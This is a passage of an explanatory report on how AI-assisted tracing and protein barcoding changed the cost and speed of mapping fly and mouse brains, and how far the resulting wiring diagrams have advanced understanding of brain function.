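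The two general models also did poorly on synapses. Checking synapse detection means judging whether a contact is a synapse and which side sends the signal. Without examples, neither model did much better than chance on these questions in the mouse. In the fly, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the sending side correctly 77 percent of the time without examples and 83 percent with four. After training, the best open model reached 91 percent in the fly and 94.5 percent in the mouse.

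### Giving each neuron a label

All these programs work from images in which neurons differ only in shape and position. The other approach is to make the neurons easier to tell apart before imaging them. Someone who loses track of one wire in a bundle of identical grey wires has to trace it back from the end, but if the wires have different colours, they can find it again by matching the colours on each side of the gap.

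E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, developed a method called PRISM for this purpose with several partner institutions. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) tested it on the mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. PRISM works in the following steps.

1. Researchers inject the mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 marker proteins, and chance determines which of them enter a given neuron.

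2. The neuron makes those proteins, which spread through its whole body, including the thin branches. Its set of proteins is its barcode, a row of 18 yes-or-no digits. E11 Bio (2025) puts the number of possible barcodes at 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143.

3. After removing the brain, the researchers swell a slice of it to five times its size for light microscopy.

4. They stain a few of the proteins with antibodies, photograph the slice, strip the antibodies off and repeat with others. The test took twelve rounds of imaging to cover the 18 proteins and five markers for synapses.

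5. Software uses the barcodes during segmentation to keep different neurons apart, and afterwards to join loose ends that lie near each other and have matching barcodes.

The imaged block measured about 0.01 cubic millimetres. Using barcodes and shape together, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before an error as it could using a single colour in the same tissue. This was not a comparison with electron microscopy. In one of the team's comparisons, the number of edits needed to repair the segmentation fell by about half, from 1,466 to 690.

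Matching loose ends by barcode removed more than half of the remaining split error in a test region. The merge error nearly tripled, though from a very low starting point, because neighbouring neurons sometimes have barcodes too similar to tell apart. Accuracy rose as the software used more of the 18 proteins, which suggests a larger set would improve it further.

In this test, only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the block (49 percent) contained any of the marker proteins. Of those, 120 had a barcode that no other cell shared, so just 40 percent of all the cells had a unique label. Most of the cells with duplicate barcodes contained a single protein, which allows only 18 possible barcodes. If labelling is independent from cell to cell, only about a quarter of connections would have labelled neurons on both sides, even with perfect tracing.

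Larger volumes will contain more duplicate barcodes. The team's simulations suggest that an injection that labels a million cells would produce about 100,000 unique barcodes. Duplicates do little harm if the software compares only nearby pieces, but they make it riskier to match pieces that are far apart.

The most attractive possible use of the method is to bridge gaps where tissue is missing and images cannot help. Park and colleagues closed real gaps of about a micrometre. They simulated gaps of hundreds of micrometres by removing part of the data and testing whether the barcodes could reconnect the rest. They call this a promising direction for future research. They have not yet used the method to produce a proofread wiring diagram or counted the hours that would take.

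The voxels were 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, coarser than the 10 to 20 nanometres that connectomics teams usually want, so the thinnest axons would be only one or two voxels wide. Because viruses must deliver the barcodes to living neurons, the method can't label most human samples, which reach the laboratory after surgery or death.

### What people still have to do

Autoproof, SHAPE and the *ConnectomeBench2* network all learned from neurons that people had verified or corrected. Rieger and colleagues tried replacing different proportions of SHAPE's training data with synthetic examples, and 10 percent worked best. They concluded that real neurons contain information that the generated ones lack. *ConnectomeBench2* suggests that people may need to label far fewer examples for a new species if the network selects which ones they label next, but they would still have to label some.

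People also have to audit what the software does, which can take little work. Huang and colleagues reviewed 2,000 proposed joins before accepting 200,000, and a random sample of 2,000 can measure an error rate of 3 percent to within about 0.75 percentage points. But an audit on one tissue is weak evidence about another, because accuracy can fall on unfamiliar images. A project that moves to a new species or microscope has to repeat the audit.

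The team must decide which errors it can accept, and that depends on what the map is for. Rieger and colleagues compared their programs at the setting that gave the fewest total errors, which treats a merge as no worse than a split. A team that pays proofreaders would choose a stricter setting, as would a scientist looking for the strongest connections in a map. A scientist who only wants to know which types of cell a neuron contacts could accept more merges.

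Proofreaders still decide cases where the images are ambiguous, and they are sometimes wrong. In the audit of Autoproof, the measured precision depended on whether the team counted "indeterminate" joins as right or wrong, and the final threshold relied on the assessments of one of the two proofreaders. Benchmarks have a similar weakness. The first ConnectomeBench assumed that a proofread neuron contains no merge errors, so a program would be penalized for spotting one that people had missed. A test built on human corrections can measure how well software agrees with proofreaders, but not whether it is more accurate than they are. Showing that would take evidence from outside the images, which protein barcodes might one day supply.

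Most of the time savings are still estimates for future maps. Google Research writes that verifying and annotating the neurons of a fruit fly's brain still takes years of human effort.

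## How much sooner were whole projects finished?

Connectome projects became much bigger as software took over the tracing, but they hardly became shorter. The worm project took 10 to 15 years to map about 300 neurons. The map of the female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, came out 11 years after its makers fixed the tissue, and Google Research calls the male fly's map the result of a decade-long partnership. A project's length depends on the amount of labour, but also on how many people share the work, how long the microscopes run and which stages overlap.

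### Two fly maps, stage by stage

The female fly's brain was chemically treated in 2013. *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* reports about three weeks of cutting the brain into 7,062 sections and about 16 months of imaging. The images were published in July 2018. A year later, Li and Maitin-Shepard (2019) announced Google's automatic reconstruction of the whole brain in *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain*. FlyWire used a separate segmentation by Seung's group, and Dorkenwald and colleagues also date the start of FlyWire's proofreading to 2019. *Nature* published the finished map in October 2024.

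Imaging took about 2,666 hours of a microscopist's work, or 1.3 person-years. That was only 4 percent of the combined labour of imaging and proofreading, but imaging took about a fifth of the two stages' combined calendar time.

Imaging took much longer than the microscopes' speed required. Each of the team's two main machines recorded 27 million pixels a second, including the time spent changing samples. At that rate, the two together could have taken all the images in about 550 hours, or 14 weeks of normal working hours. But one microscopist ran both during business hours, sections with debris needed a second, gentler pass, and a robot that could change samples unattended was still in development for most of the project.

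For the male fly, seven microscopes imaged separate slabs in parallel and finished in 13 months, while one microscope would have needed more than seven years. The team also overlapped its stages. According to Berg and colleagues, people were correcting the right half of the brain before the images of the left half and the nerve cord were ready.

The overlap saved time but made the joining harder. By the time the software attached the left half of the brain to the right, proofreaders had corrected much of the right half, so the team added rules to stop the new joins from creating merge errors in finished neurons. The software also had to bend the two sets of images to make them meet at the neck, and it bent them only there to avoid disturbing corrected neurons deeper in the brain.

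| | Female fly, brain | Male fly, brain and nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| Project under way | 2013 | by 2020 |
| Imaging | 16 months, up to three microscopes | 13 months, seven microscopes |
| Proofreading | up to five years, from 2019 | three years |
| Overlap | hand tracing began before imaging ended | proofreading of one part began before the others were ready |
| Journal publication | October 2024 | September 2026 |

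Scientists could use the data from both projects earlier than the publication dates suggest. In FlyWire's early years, laboratories corrected the neurons they wanted to study and could work with them long before the map was complete. The team that mapped the male fly posted its map and a draft of the paper in October 2025, about eleven months before *Cell* published the paper.

### Fewer people or less time

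When Janelia's fly project began, Gerry Rubin, the biologist behind it, estimated that tracing every connection by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years, according to HHMI, the medical institute that runs Janelia. His estimate gives a rough idea of the schedule without AI.

Proofreading the male fly took 44 person-years over three years, the equivalent of about 15 people working full time. That was about 114 times less labour than in Rubin's plan, but the tracing stage was only about 7 times shorter because the full-time-equivalent staff was also 17 times smaller. Janelia could have gone faster with the people it had. Its 29 proofreaders would have supplied 87 person-years by working full time for three years, so on average they spent about half their time on this map.

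The 114-fold figure is uncertain because estimates of the labour needed for hand tracing range from a few hundred person-years to 50,000. But any large labour saving can be split in this way between a smaller staff and a shorter project, and nobody was likely to hire 250 tracers for 20 years.

The gain in time is smaller still when measured over the whole programme. Janelia released its map of half a fly brain in January 2020, and Januszewski and Jain (2020) announced it for Google in *Releasing the Drosophila Hemibrain Connectome*. The Economist described the map at the time as more than a decade in the making. Janelia therefore needed at least 16 years to reach the complete male map, compared with the 20 that Rubin had expected for tracing alone. Those years included developing microscopes and software that later projects can reuse, so mapping the next fly should take much less time.

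Earlier maps also help researchers name cells after proofreading. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male fly's neurons to cell types in existing maps. Naming the cells of the left optic lobe went much faster than naming those of the right, because the team could compare the two sides.

Comparing the lengths of projects leaves out the 38 years between the worm map of 1986 and the female fly map of 2024. For most of that time nobody was trying to map a whole adult fly brain, because it would have taken too much labour and microscopes were too slow. If AI made such a project worth starting sooner, it may have saved decades, though part of that saving would be due to faster microscopes, which were also necessary.

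### Amdahl's law

When only part of a process improves, Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here S is how many times cheaper or faster the whole process becomes, p is the share of the original cost or time spent on the improved part (between 0 and 1), and s is how many times cheaper or faster that part becomes. The term 1 − p is the share that stays the same, and p / s is what remains of the improved part.

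Suppose proofreading is 95 percent of the cost of mapping a mouse brain and becomes 84 times cheaper, the gain that PATHFINDER's developers think possible. The whole project then becomes

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 84) = 1 / (0.05 + 0.0113) ≈ 16 times cheaper.

Even if proofreading cost nothing, the other 5 percent of the original cost would remain, so the project could become at most 20 times cheaper. After the 84-fold reduction in proofreading cost, those other costs make up 82 percent of the new total. Halving the cost of proofreading again would raise the overall reduction only from 16-fold to 18-fold.

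The result depends heavily on p. The 95 percent figure comes from the high end of Payne's cost range, and at the low end proofreading is 86 percent of the total. The table also includes the 28-fold and 6-fold reductions that other evidence about PATHFINDER suggests.

| Proofreading becomes | Whole project, if proofreading was 95% of the cost | Whole project, if it was 86% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times cheaper | 4.8 times cheaper | 3.5 times cheaper |
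| 28 times cheaper | 12 times cheaper | 5.9 times cheaper |
| 84 times cheaper | 16 times cheaper | 6.7 times cheaper |
| free | 20 times cheaper | 7.1 times cheaper |

Payne's cost estimate for a mouse brain would fall from $8–22 billion to $1.2–1.4 billion, and nearly all of the remaining cost would be for imaging, alignment and segmentation.

### Why a project's length follows different rules

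The calculation above is about money. Costs add up the same way whether the stages happen one after another or all at once, so Amdahl's law applies to them directly. It applies to time only if each stage starts only after the previous one ends. When stages overlap, the length of the project depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order.

Suppose imaging a mouse brain takes four years. Proofreaders start after the first year, when enough images are ready, and need ten years, so the project takes 11 years. If proofreading were 84 times faster, those ten years of work would shrink to about six weeks, but proofreaders would still have to wait for the last images. The project would end soon after year four, so it would finish less than three times sooner, although its cost may have fallen 16-fold.

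Faster proofreading also changes which purchases are worthwhile. In the original plan, doubling the number of microscopes would have saved almost no time, because people would still have been correcting neurons years after the last image was taken. Once proofreading takes six weeks, doubling the microscopes cuts the project's duration nearly in half.

Hiring more proofreaders can also shorten proofreading, within limits. Janelia gives new proofreaders at least six weeks of training, and almost all of those who worked on the male fly map had worked on earlier maps. A mouse project that needed thousands of proofreaders could not recruit them from a field this small.

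### What a mouse brain would still have to wait for

A mouse's brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, nearly 30,000 times that of the synapse-bearing part of a fly's brain. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) calculated what imaging a whole mouse brain would involve.

The tissue has to be stained and cut before anyone can photograph it. Recent staining methods work on whole mouse brains, but cutting remains slow. One automated system cuts more than 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick. A single machine would take about eight and a half years to cut a whole mouse brain into about 12.5 million sections. About 12,500 of them would be missing if the loss rate were 0.1 percent, as it was in the part of its tissue that MICrONS kept. Wider blades would reduce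 the number of sections, and several machines could share the work.

By one estimate, about twenty microscopes, each scanning with 91 electron beams at once, would take about four years to image the brain with 10-nanometre voxels. A 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image H01, a cubic millimetre of human brain. After adjusting for voxel size, the estimate assumes that each new microscope would be about three times as fast as that one. The extra beams would make it about 1.5 times as fast, and the remaining factor of two would have to come from less idle time and faster handling.

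Instruments for this work cost roughly $0.5 million to $10 million each, so twenty could cost up to $200 million. Collins and colleagues compare what $100 million would buy for finer imaging, with pixels about 4 nanometres wide. Twenty-five of the 61-beam machines would take 17.5 years, and 400 modified second-hand microscopes would take 3.75 years. A newer design costs $500,000, and 200 of those could finish in 0.69 years if they never stopped. At the 65 percent running time that the microscope's developers used in their projection, they would take about a year. In practice, the female fly's imaging fell well short of its machines' rated speed.

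Storage is difficult more because of the amount of data than because of the price. With one byte per voxel, images of a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would fill 500 petabytes, and at the voxel size MICrONS used they would fill nearly 800 petabytes. At the $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues give for hard disks in 2023, one uncompressed copy would cost between $5 million and $9 million. Moving the data is harder than storing it. Sending an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take two and a half years, so a project would have to do its computing near its microscopes or compress the images as they arrive. One recent method compressed such images up to 128-fold without making the segmentation much worse.

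Processing H01 took about a million hours on TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. At the same rate, a mouse brain would need about 500 million hours, or four years on 14,000 chips. The 10-nanometre plan, with its coarser voxels, would need roughly half as many hours. At a dollar per chip-hour, computing alone would cost $250 million to $500 million.

How soon a project finishes also depends on funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding a project to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, including the hippocampus, according to HigherGov's *Brain Connects*, a listing of the grant. That would be ten times the size of the MICrONS volume but only 2 percent of the brain. The project is meant to show that the method could work on a whole mouse brain. Nobody has yet committed the billion dollars or more needed to image and process the rest, and a team that has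 to win a new grant every few years may spend longer waiting for funding than for images.

### Speeding up the microscopes

Cheaper proofreading leaves imaging as the largest remaining cost, so several groups are trying to make imaging faster. A team from Harvard and MIT spent five years developing one such system, SmartEM, with a microscope manufacturer and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It uses a neural network to control an ordinary single-beam microscope. Harvard's *Want to speed brain research?* describes three steps. The microscope first scans the whole sample quickly at low quality. The network then picks out the places that matter, such as synapses and spots where software would probably make a tracing error, and the microscope rescans only those slowly. Finally, an algorithm blends the two sets of images so that they look uniform.

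The developers say this makes scanning about seven times faster. A complete scan of a worm would normally take a single-beam microscope about 1,400 hours, and SmartEM did it in 200. If the machines run day and night, that is eight days instead of 58.

Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose the quick scan takes a tenth of the time of a slow one. Scanning could then become at most ten times faster, even with no rescanning, and a sevenfold gain would leave time to rescan only about 4 percent of the image. Cutting the tissue and changing the samples take as long as before. For a worm, the seven weeks saved are also small compared with the labour of tracing.

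SmartEM's larger effect may be to let more labs do the imaging, because it uses single-beam microscopes, which many universities already own. Multibeam machines cost several million dollars. The developers tested SmartEM on small samples from a worm, a mouse and a human, so its value for a very large volume is still a projection. The NIH programme that funds the 10-cubic-millimetre project also supports work on this kind of imaging, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

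Expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue in a gel before imaging it with light, could replace electron microscopy. Light microscopes are cheaper and can image a whole plane at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think expansion microscopy may be the more affordable way to map mammalian brains, partly because it also allows the protein barcodes that could reduce proofreading. But Collins and colleagues point out that no high-throughput version exists yet, and their own estimates combine an expansion method from one laboratory with microscopes from others. Expanding a mouse brain 24-fold in every direction would turn half a millilitre of tissue into about seven litres of fragile gel, which researchers would have to cut up without distorting the pieces.

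A University of Chicago team has $4.8 million over three years to adapt another technique, photoemission electron microscopy, to brain imaging, UChicago reports.

### Larger brains and more of them

As proofreading took less labor per neuron, teams mostly made larger maps instead of making the same maps sooner. From the half-brain map of 2020 to the male fly map, the number of neurons rose more than sixfold, while the proofreading for each project stayed between 33 and 50 person-years.

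If Janelia had repeated its half-brain map at FlyWire's rate per metre of fibre or the rate per neuron for the male fly, proofreading would have taken about 7 to 12 person-years instead of 50. The equivalent of 15 full-time proofreaders would have finished in five to ten months instead of more than three years. Nobody repeated the half-brain map, because a first map of a whole brain was much more valuable.

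The next projects follow the same pattern. Google Research writes that reducing manual correction lets groups take on larger brains within reasonable budgets and timelines, and that its current work includes the zebrafish and part of the mouse brain. The NIH project is attempting to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain instead of repeating a single cubic millimetre.

Teams have also used the time saved to map more individuals. MRC LMB says the earlier map of the female brain made the first comparison between the sexes possible, and another team has since mapped a female's brain and nerve cord together. Mapping more individuals also helps to separate real differences from accidents of development. Berg and colleagues found a type of visual neuron in the female's optic lobes but not in the male's right lobe. They later found it in the male's left lobe, so its absence on the right was probably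 an error in that fly's development.

Some researchers now prefer many small projects to one enormous one. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the female fly's brain, leads a new observatory that will offer high-throughput electron microscopy to scientists who don't have it. The US National Science Foundation is paying $19 million for it over five years, according to the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*. Its users might study a shark's eye, or a parasite that crosses the blood-brain barrier. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock would rather build a pipeline for smaller, comparative projects than look for another "Mount Everest" to map. Such an observatory could greatly increase the number of finished maps without speeding up any large one.

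### What to count as a speedup

The size of the speedup depends heavily on what is held fixed. With the same map and number of proofreaders, proofreading half a fly brain became roughly four to eight times faster between 2020 and the male fly map. The time needed to map a complete nervous system barely fell between the worm and the fly, because the fly is so much bigger. The number of neurons mapped per project year rose more than 400-fold, from about 20–30 for the worm to 12,700 for the female fly.

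Someone who wants to know when a particular map will be ready should use the first kind of figure and check that proofreading is still the stage that holds the project up. The number of neurons mapped per year is better for judging how much data the field will produce, but it is a poor guide to waiting times because teams choose the size of their next project with the new tools in mind. Wellcome's proposed map of the mouse brain, with about 500 times as many neurons as the fly's, would take 10 to 15 years, as long as the worm's map took.

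## Did cheaper wiring diagrams speed up discovery about the brain?

Cheaper wiring diagrams have made it much faster to find out which neurons connect to which. They have also helped scientists choose experiments, and in a few well-studied fly circuits they support predictions that mostly hold up in living animals. The evidence that they have sped up the rest of neuroscience is much weaker. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines a brain's activity, and researchers still have to test each idea in a living animal.

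### Looking connections up

Scientists used to have to trace a fly neuron and then its partners to find out what fed into it. FlyWire's website, Codex, now has a page for each neuron that lists its input and output cells. In Pioneer Works' *Mapping a Tiny Mind*, Philipp Schlegel, one of FlyWire's project leads, says ten minutes of browsing now gives as much as four years of a PhD once did.

The remark is less exaggerated than it sounds. Four years of full-time work is about 8,000 hours, enough to trace about 700 neurons by hand at 11.2 hours each. Anyone can now look up that many in a few minutes. But few students spend a whole PhD tracing. If a four-year project were half tracing and half experiments, instant tracing would cut it to two years.

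Being able to look up connections also changes which questions scientists can ask. People tracing neurons by hand had to choose a circuit first, so they mostly found connected neurons where they already had a reason to look. With the whole brain mapped, a scientist can start from any neuron and follow its connections to parts of the brain nobody had linked to it.

The maps have also produced a catalogue of cell types. Dorkenwald and colleagues report more than 8,400 types in the female brain, including many in regions that the earlier half-brain map mostly left out. Types are useful because the same ones recur from fly to fly, so laboratories can combine results from different animals. The early catalogues were provisional. Berg and colleagues report that researchers had to revise more than 44 percent of the cell types when they matched the half-brain map to FlyWire, but only about 4 percent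 of FlyWire's neurons when the male was added. The catalogue seems to be settling, but it doesn't explain what the types do.

### A fly brain in a computer

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) is the best evidence that an automated map can lead to findings about function. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned FlyWire's map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons and tested the simulation's predictions on living flies.

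Each simulated neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Firing raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on which chemical the sending neuron releases, which other software had predicted from the images. The team took almost all the settings from earlier experiments and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse. With these settings, a neuron reaches its threshold if it has roughly 50 excitatory synapses from cells that fire 100 times a second.

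The team first activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and one motor neuron lifts the tube's largest segment. That motor neuron fired in every simulation when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. After the team shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

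For the largest test, the team used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a lamp can switch them on. They switched on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in ten flies per type, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also lifted the proboscis.

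The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. It is more impressive that the simulation found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm.

A second test overturned researchers' earlier suggestion that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons, attract flies to weak salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. In living flies, switching them on reduced the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar. Switching on the neurons that sense bitter tastes stopped the response to both, as the simulation had also predicted.

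A third test concerned how flies clean their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in the cleaning circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly excite that cell, although someone reading the map would expect both to. The team confirmed the prediction by switching on each group in living flies and watching the cell with calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that hold the cell back, though the team had tested that explanation only in the simulation.

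Across all the tests, 91 percent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Without the 106 types in the proboscis test, where most of the answers were "no effect", 84 percent of the remaining 58 predictions agreed.

The simulation's failures are informative too. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so the simulation can't represent a neuron that works by silencing one that is normally active. One type, Phantom, triggers feeding in living flies but not in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences a neuron that would otherwise hold feeding back. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the simulation leaves out.

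The model made far more predictions than the team could test. A computer can silence simulated neurons one after another, but each test in a fly needs a strain bred so that light affects only the chosen cells. The team used an existing collection of strains. Repeating the proboscis test for all 11,691 cell types in the male fly would take about 117,000 flies and a suitable strain for every type, and would answer only one question about one movement.

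### Predicting what the eye's neurons do

The fly's visual system provides a different test, because neuroscientists had already recorded the activity of many of its neurons. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial neural network with the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron. The wiring diagram fixed which of the network's 45,669 neurons connected and how many synapses they shared, which left the team 734 unknown numbers to estimate, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. Without the diagram, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

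The researchers found the unknown numbers by training the network to detect movement in film clips, a task that this part of the fly's brain is thought to perform. The training used no recordings of neural activity. Since different settings might solve the task equally well, they trained 50 versions and studied the ten that performed best.

The team compared the network's activity with recordings from 26 earlier studies and did no new experiments on living flies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the ten networks predicted the right preference for all 32 neuron types where it was known. The networks also correctly identified the neurons that respond to movement in a particular direction.

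The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the team chose the ten networks by how well they detected movement, not by how well they matched the recordings. But the recordings had already been published, and the team knew which task to train for because movement detection is among the best-understood functions of the fly's brain. The networks also predicted that a cell type called TmY3 responds to movement, which would be a new finding if experiments confirm it.

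Predicting activity well required both the map and the task. Networks with the correct wiring and random settings predicted the cells' preference for light or dark but did poorly on the direction of movement. Networks trained on the right task but with only a coarse version of the wiring, which recorded connections between cell types rather than individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

This study is better evidence that wiring diagrams are useful than that making them cheaper speeds up discovery. Lappalainen and colleagues built their diagram from several partial reconstructions of the fly's visual system, so they did not need a diagram of the whole brain.

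FlyWire's complete map of the fly's visual system has since led to predictions about other functions. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) argues from the connections alone that six cell types help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines. Seung proposes experiments to test this but leaves them to others.

### What the male fly added

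Earlier research on sex differences focused on individual cell types that use *fruitless* and *doublesex*, two genes that help determine a fly's sex. With a map of each sex, Berg and colleagues could compare all the cell types at once. They found 7,205 types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ in shape, 262 that only the male has and 69 that only the female has.

The differences between the sexes are concentrated in higher brain centres, while sensory and motor neurons are mostly the same. The unusual neurons are few, but MRC LMB reports that 12 percent of the neurons in the male's brain have different wiring, because each unusual neuron connects to many ordinary ones. In several places the same sensory signal reaches different circuits in the two sexes, which could explain why males and females respond differently to the same smell.

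Another study of the male, *Networks of sexually dimorphic neurons that regulate social behaviors in Drosophila*, examines the neurons involved in mating and fighting in more detail. Scientists had already found by experiment that a group called P1 promotes courtship song and aggression. The map shows that this group and its close relatives include 48 cell types, which form a dense network with other neurons that only males have.

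These discoveries are about structure, and the claims about behaviour are still predictions, except where earlier experiments had already tested the cells. Berg and colleagues point out that one neuron running from the brain to the nerve cord inhibits another with similar inputs, which suggests that the two have opposing effects. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, although fly strains for both neurons exist. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the effects of routing signals differently in males and females still need to be studied.

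The same is true of taste. Flies taste with their legs, wings and throat as well as their mouthparts, and nobody had traced all of their taste neurons before, according to the Champalimaud Foundation (2026), where much of the work took place. The new map follows these neurons through the brain to the ones that control swallowing, walking and the release of insulin (The Transmitter, *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action*, 2026). In a Champalimaud statement quoted by Live Science, Inês de Haan Vicente, who worked on the map, calls it a "hypothesis-generation tool". For example, a scientist who wants to know how taste affects walking can use it to choose which neurons to manipulate first.

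A wiring diagram can save scientists a lot of time by helping them choose which neurons to test. Suppose 200 types of neuron might link a taste to a movement, but only ten do. A scientist testing them in random order would have to test about 180 types to find nine of the ten on average. If a wiring diagram narrowed the candidates to 20, including nine of the right ones, 20 tests would be enough. Each test would take as long as before, but the testing would take a ninth of the time overall. This is probably the main way that cheap wiring diagrams speed up discovery, and the time saved depends on how accurately they narrow the candidates.

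### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm is the strongest counterexample. Its complete wiring diagram has been available since 1986, so the cost of mapping has not been an obstacle for forty years. Yet scientists still cannot explain how its 300 neurons produce its behaviour, as Jain and Lichtman concede. If a lack of maps were the main thing holding neuroscience back, the worm should have been the first animal whose behaviour scientists could predict.

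The wiring diagram alone did not predict well how a signal spreads through the worm's nervous system, according to experiments cited by Shiu and colleagues. Some of the signals travel outside synapses, as chemicals that drift between cells, and the diagram doesn't show them.

The worm's map has been of some use. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations based on the worm's wiring, placed in a simulated body, now reproduce specific behaviours. But this is much easier than predicting what the animal will do in a new situation.

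The fly simulation may have done better partly because of the circuits its makers chose. Feeding and antenna cleaning rely on short routes from a sense organ to a movement, and earlier experiments had already identified many of the neurons involved. A simulation that ignores mood, hunger and memory is more likely to work for these behaviours than for ones that depend on those factors.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

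A map shows how many synapses two neurons share, but not how strong each synapse is. Five synapses between one pair of cell types can have more effect than ten between another, so Lappalainen and colleagues had to learn a separate strength for each connected pair through training. Strength also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, and ordinary electron microscopy shows very little about those.

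Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its visible structure. A hungry fly and a full one may have the same wiring but respond differently to sugar, so a wiring diagram can't show which state the fly is in.

The fly maps also lack gap junctions, the electrical links that the worm map included. The software that processed the fly brain images detects chemical synapses, and gap junctions are hard to see in most images of whole brains.

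Because so much is missing, researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same map. Some analyses of the fly's wiring find a short path between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the wiring to model how activity changes over time, and finds that the brain works as many small, largely independent circuits, so stimulating one has little effect on the others. It concludes that experiments will have to settle the question by stimulating neurons and measuring how far the effects travel.

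Defenders of connectomics often compare connectomes to genomes. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* that connectomes are changing neuroscience as genomes changed molecular genetics. Emory University's *Bittersweet Secrets of the Fly Brain* (2024), about a laboratory that uses FlyWire to study taste, makes the more modest comparison that neither a genome nor a connectome can solve the problem alone, but both give researchers a structure to build on. The modest comparison fits the evidence better, because the fly simulation needed the map, the predicted chemical signals and decades of measurements of fly neurons, and it still failed where other kinds of signalling were important.

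### Mapping is ahead of recording

The missing information must come largely from recordings of living brains, which cover far fewer neurons than the maps do. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a fundamental asymmetry and expect it to last for the foreseeable future.

The amount of data scientists can record from neurons at once has grown an estimated hundredfold since 2008. Calcium imaging can now cover nearly all of a young zebrafish's brain and about a million neurons in a mouse, which is about 1.4 percent of the mouse's neurons. But it is too slow to separate every individual signal. Voltage imaging can separate them, but it has reached only tens of thousands of neurons. No method has yet recorded every signal from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

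Scientists also rarely have both a brain activity recording and a wiring map from the same animal. Mapping destroys the brain, so they have to record its activity first, and nobody did that for the flies that were mapped. Researchers can match cell types between flies, but they can't check whether an unusual connection in one fly explains an unusual response in the same fly. Google Research has released a preliminary dataset with both a recording and a map for one young zebrafish.

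Even complete recordings might not be enough. If two neurons are always active together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for experiments that switch neurons on and off and measure what changes, and they describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem. Philip Shiu, who led the fly simulation, is one of the report's five authors, so this assessment doesn't come from skeptics of such simulations.

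Automated tracing made it easier to see the gap between knowing a circuit's wiring and understanding what it does. When maps were scarce, nobody could tell whether a circuit remained unexplained because its wiring was unknown or because its activity was unknown. Most strong connections in the fly are now known, so the first explanation no longer applies to them. Seung expects that scientists will commonly know far more about a nervous system's structure than about its function.

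### Does a good prediction count as understanding?

Jain and Lichtman respond to these difficulties by arguing that AI will change what it means to understand a brain. Nervous systems may have no simple explanation that a person could write down, because evolution has filled them with accidents and makeshift solutions. Jain and Lichtman therefore propose that scientists judge their understanding by whether their models can simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate artificial wiring diagrams that nobody can tell from real ones.

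By this standard, the fly simulation already counts as partial understanding of feeding, since it passed versions of the first two tests. An advantage of the proposal is that anyone can check a prediction, whereas people may disagree for years about whether an explanation is satisfying.

The third test is the weakest, because a program can learn what wiring looks like without any information about how the wiring works. Google's MoGen already generates fragments of neurons that experts can't tell from real ones, but that hasn't taught anyone what the fragments do.

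The first test has a subtler problem. A model of a circuit could match every recording used to test it and still fail in a situation that nobody had recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one.

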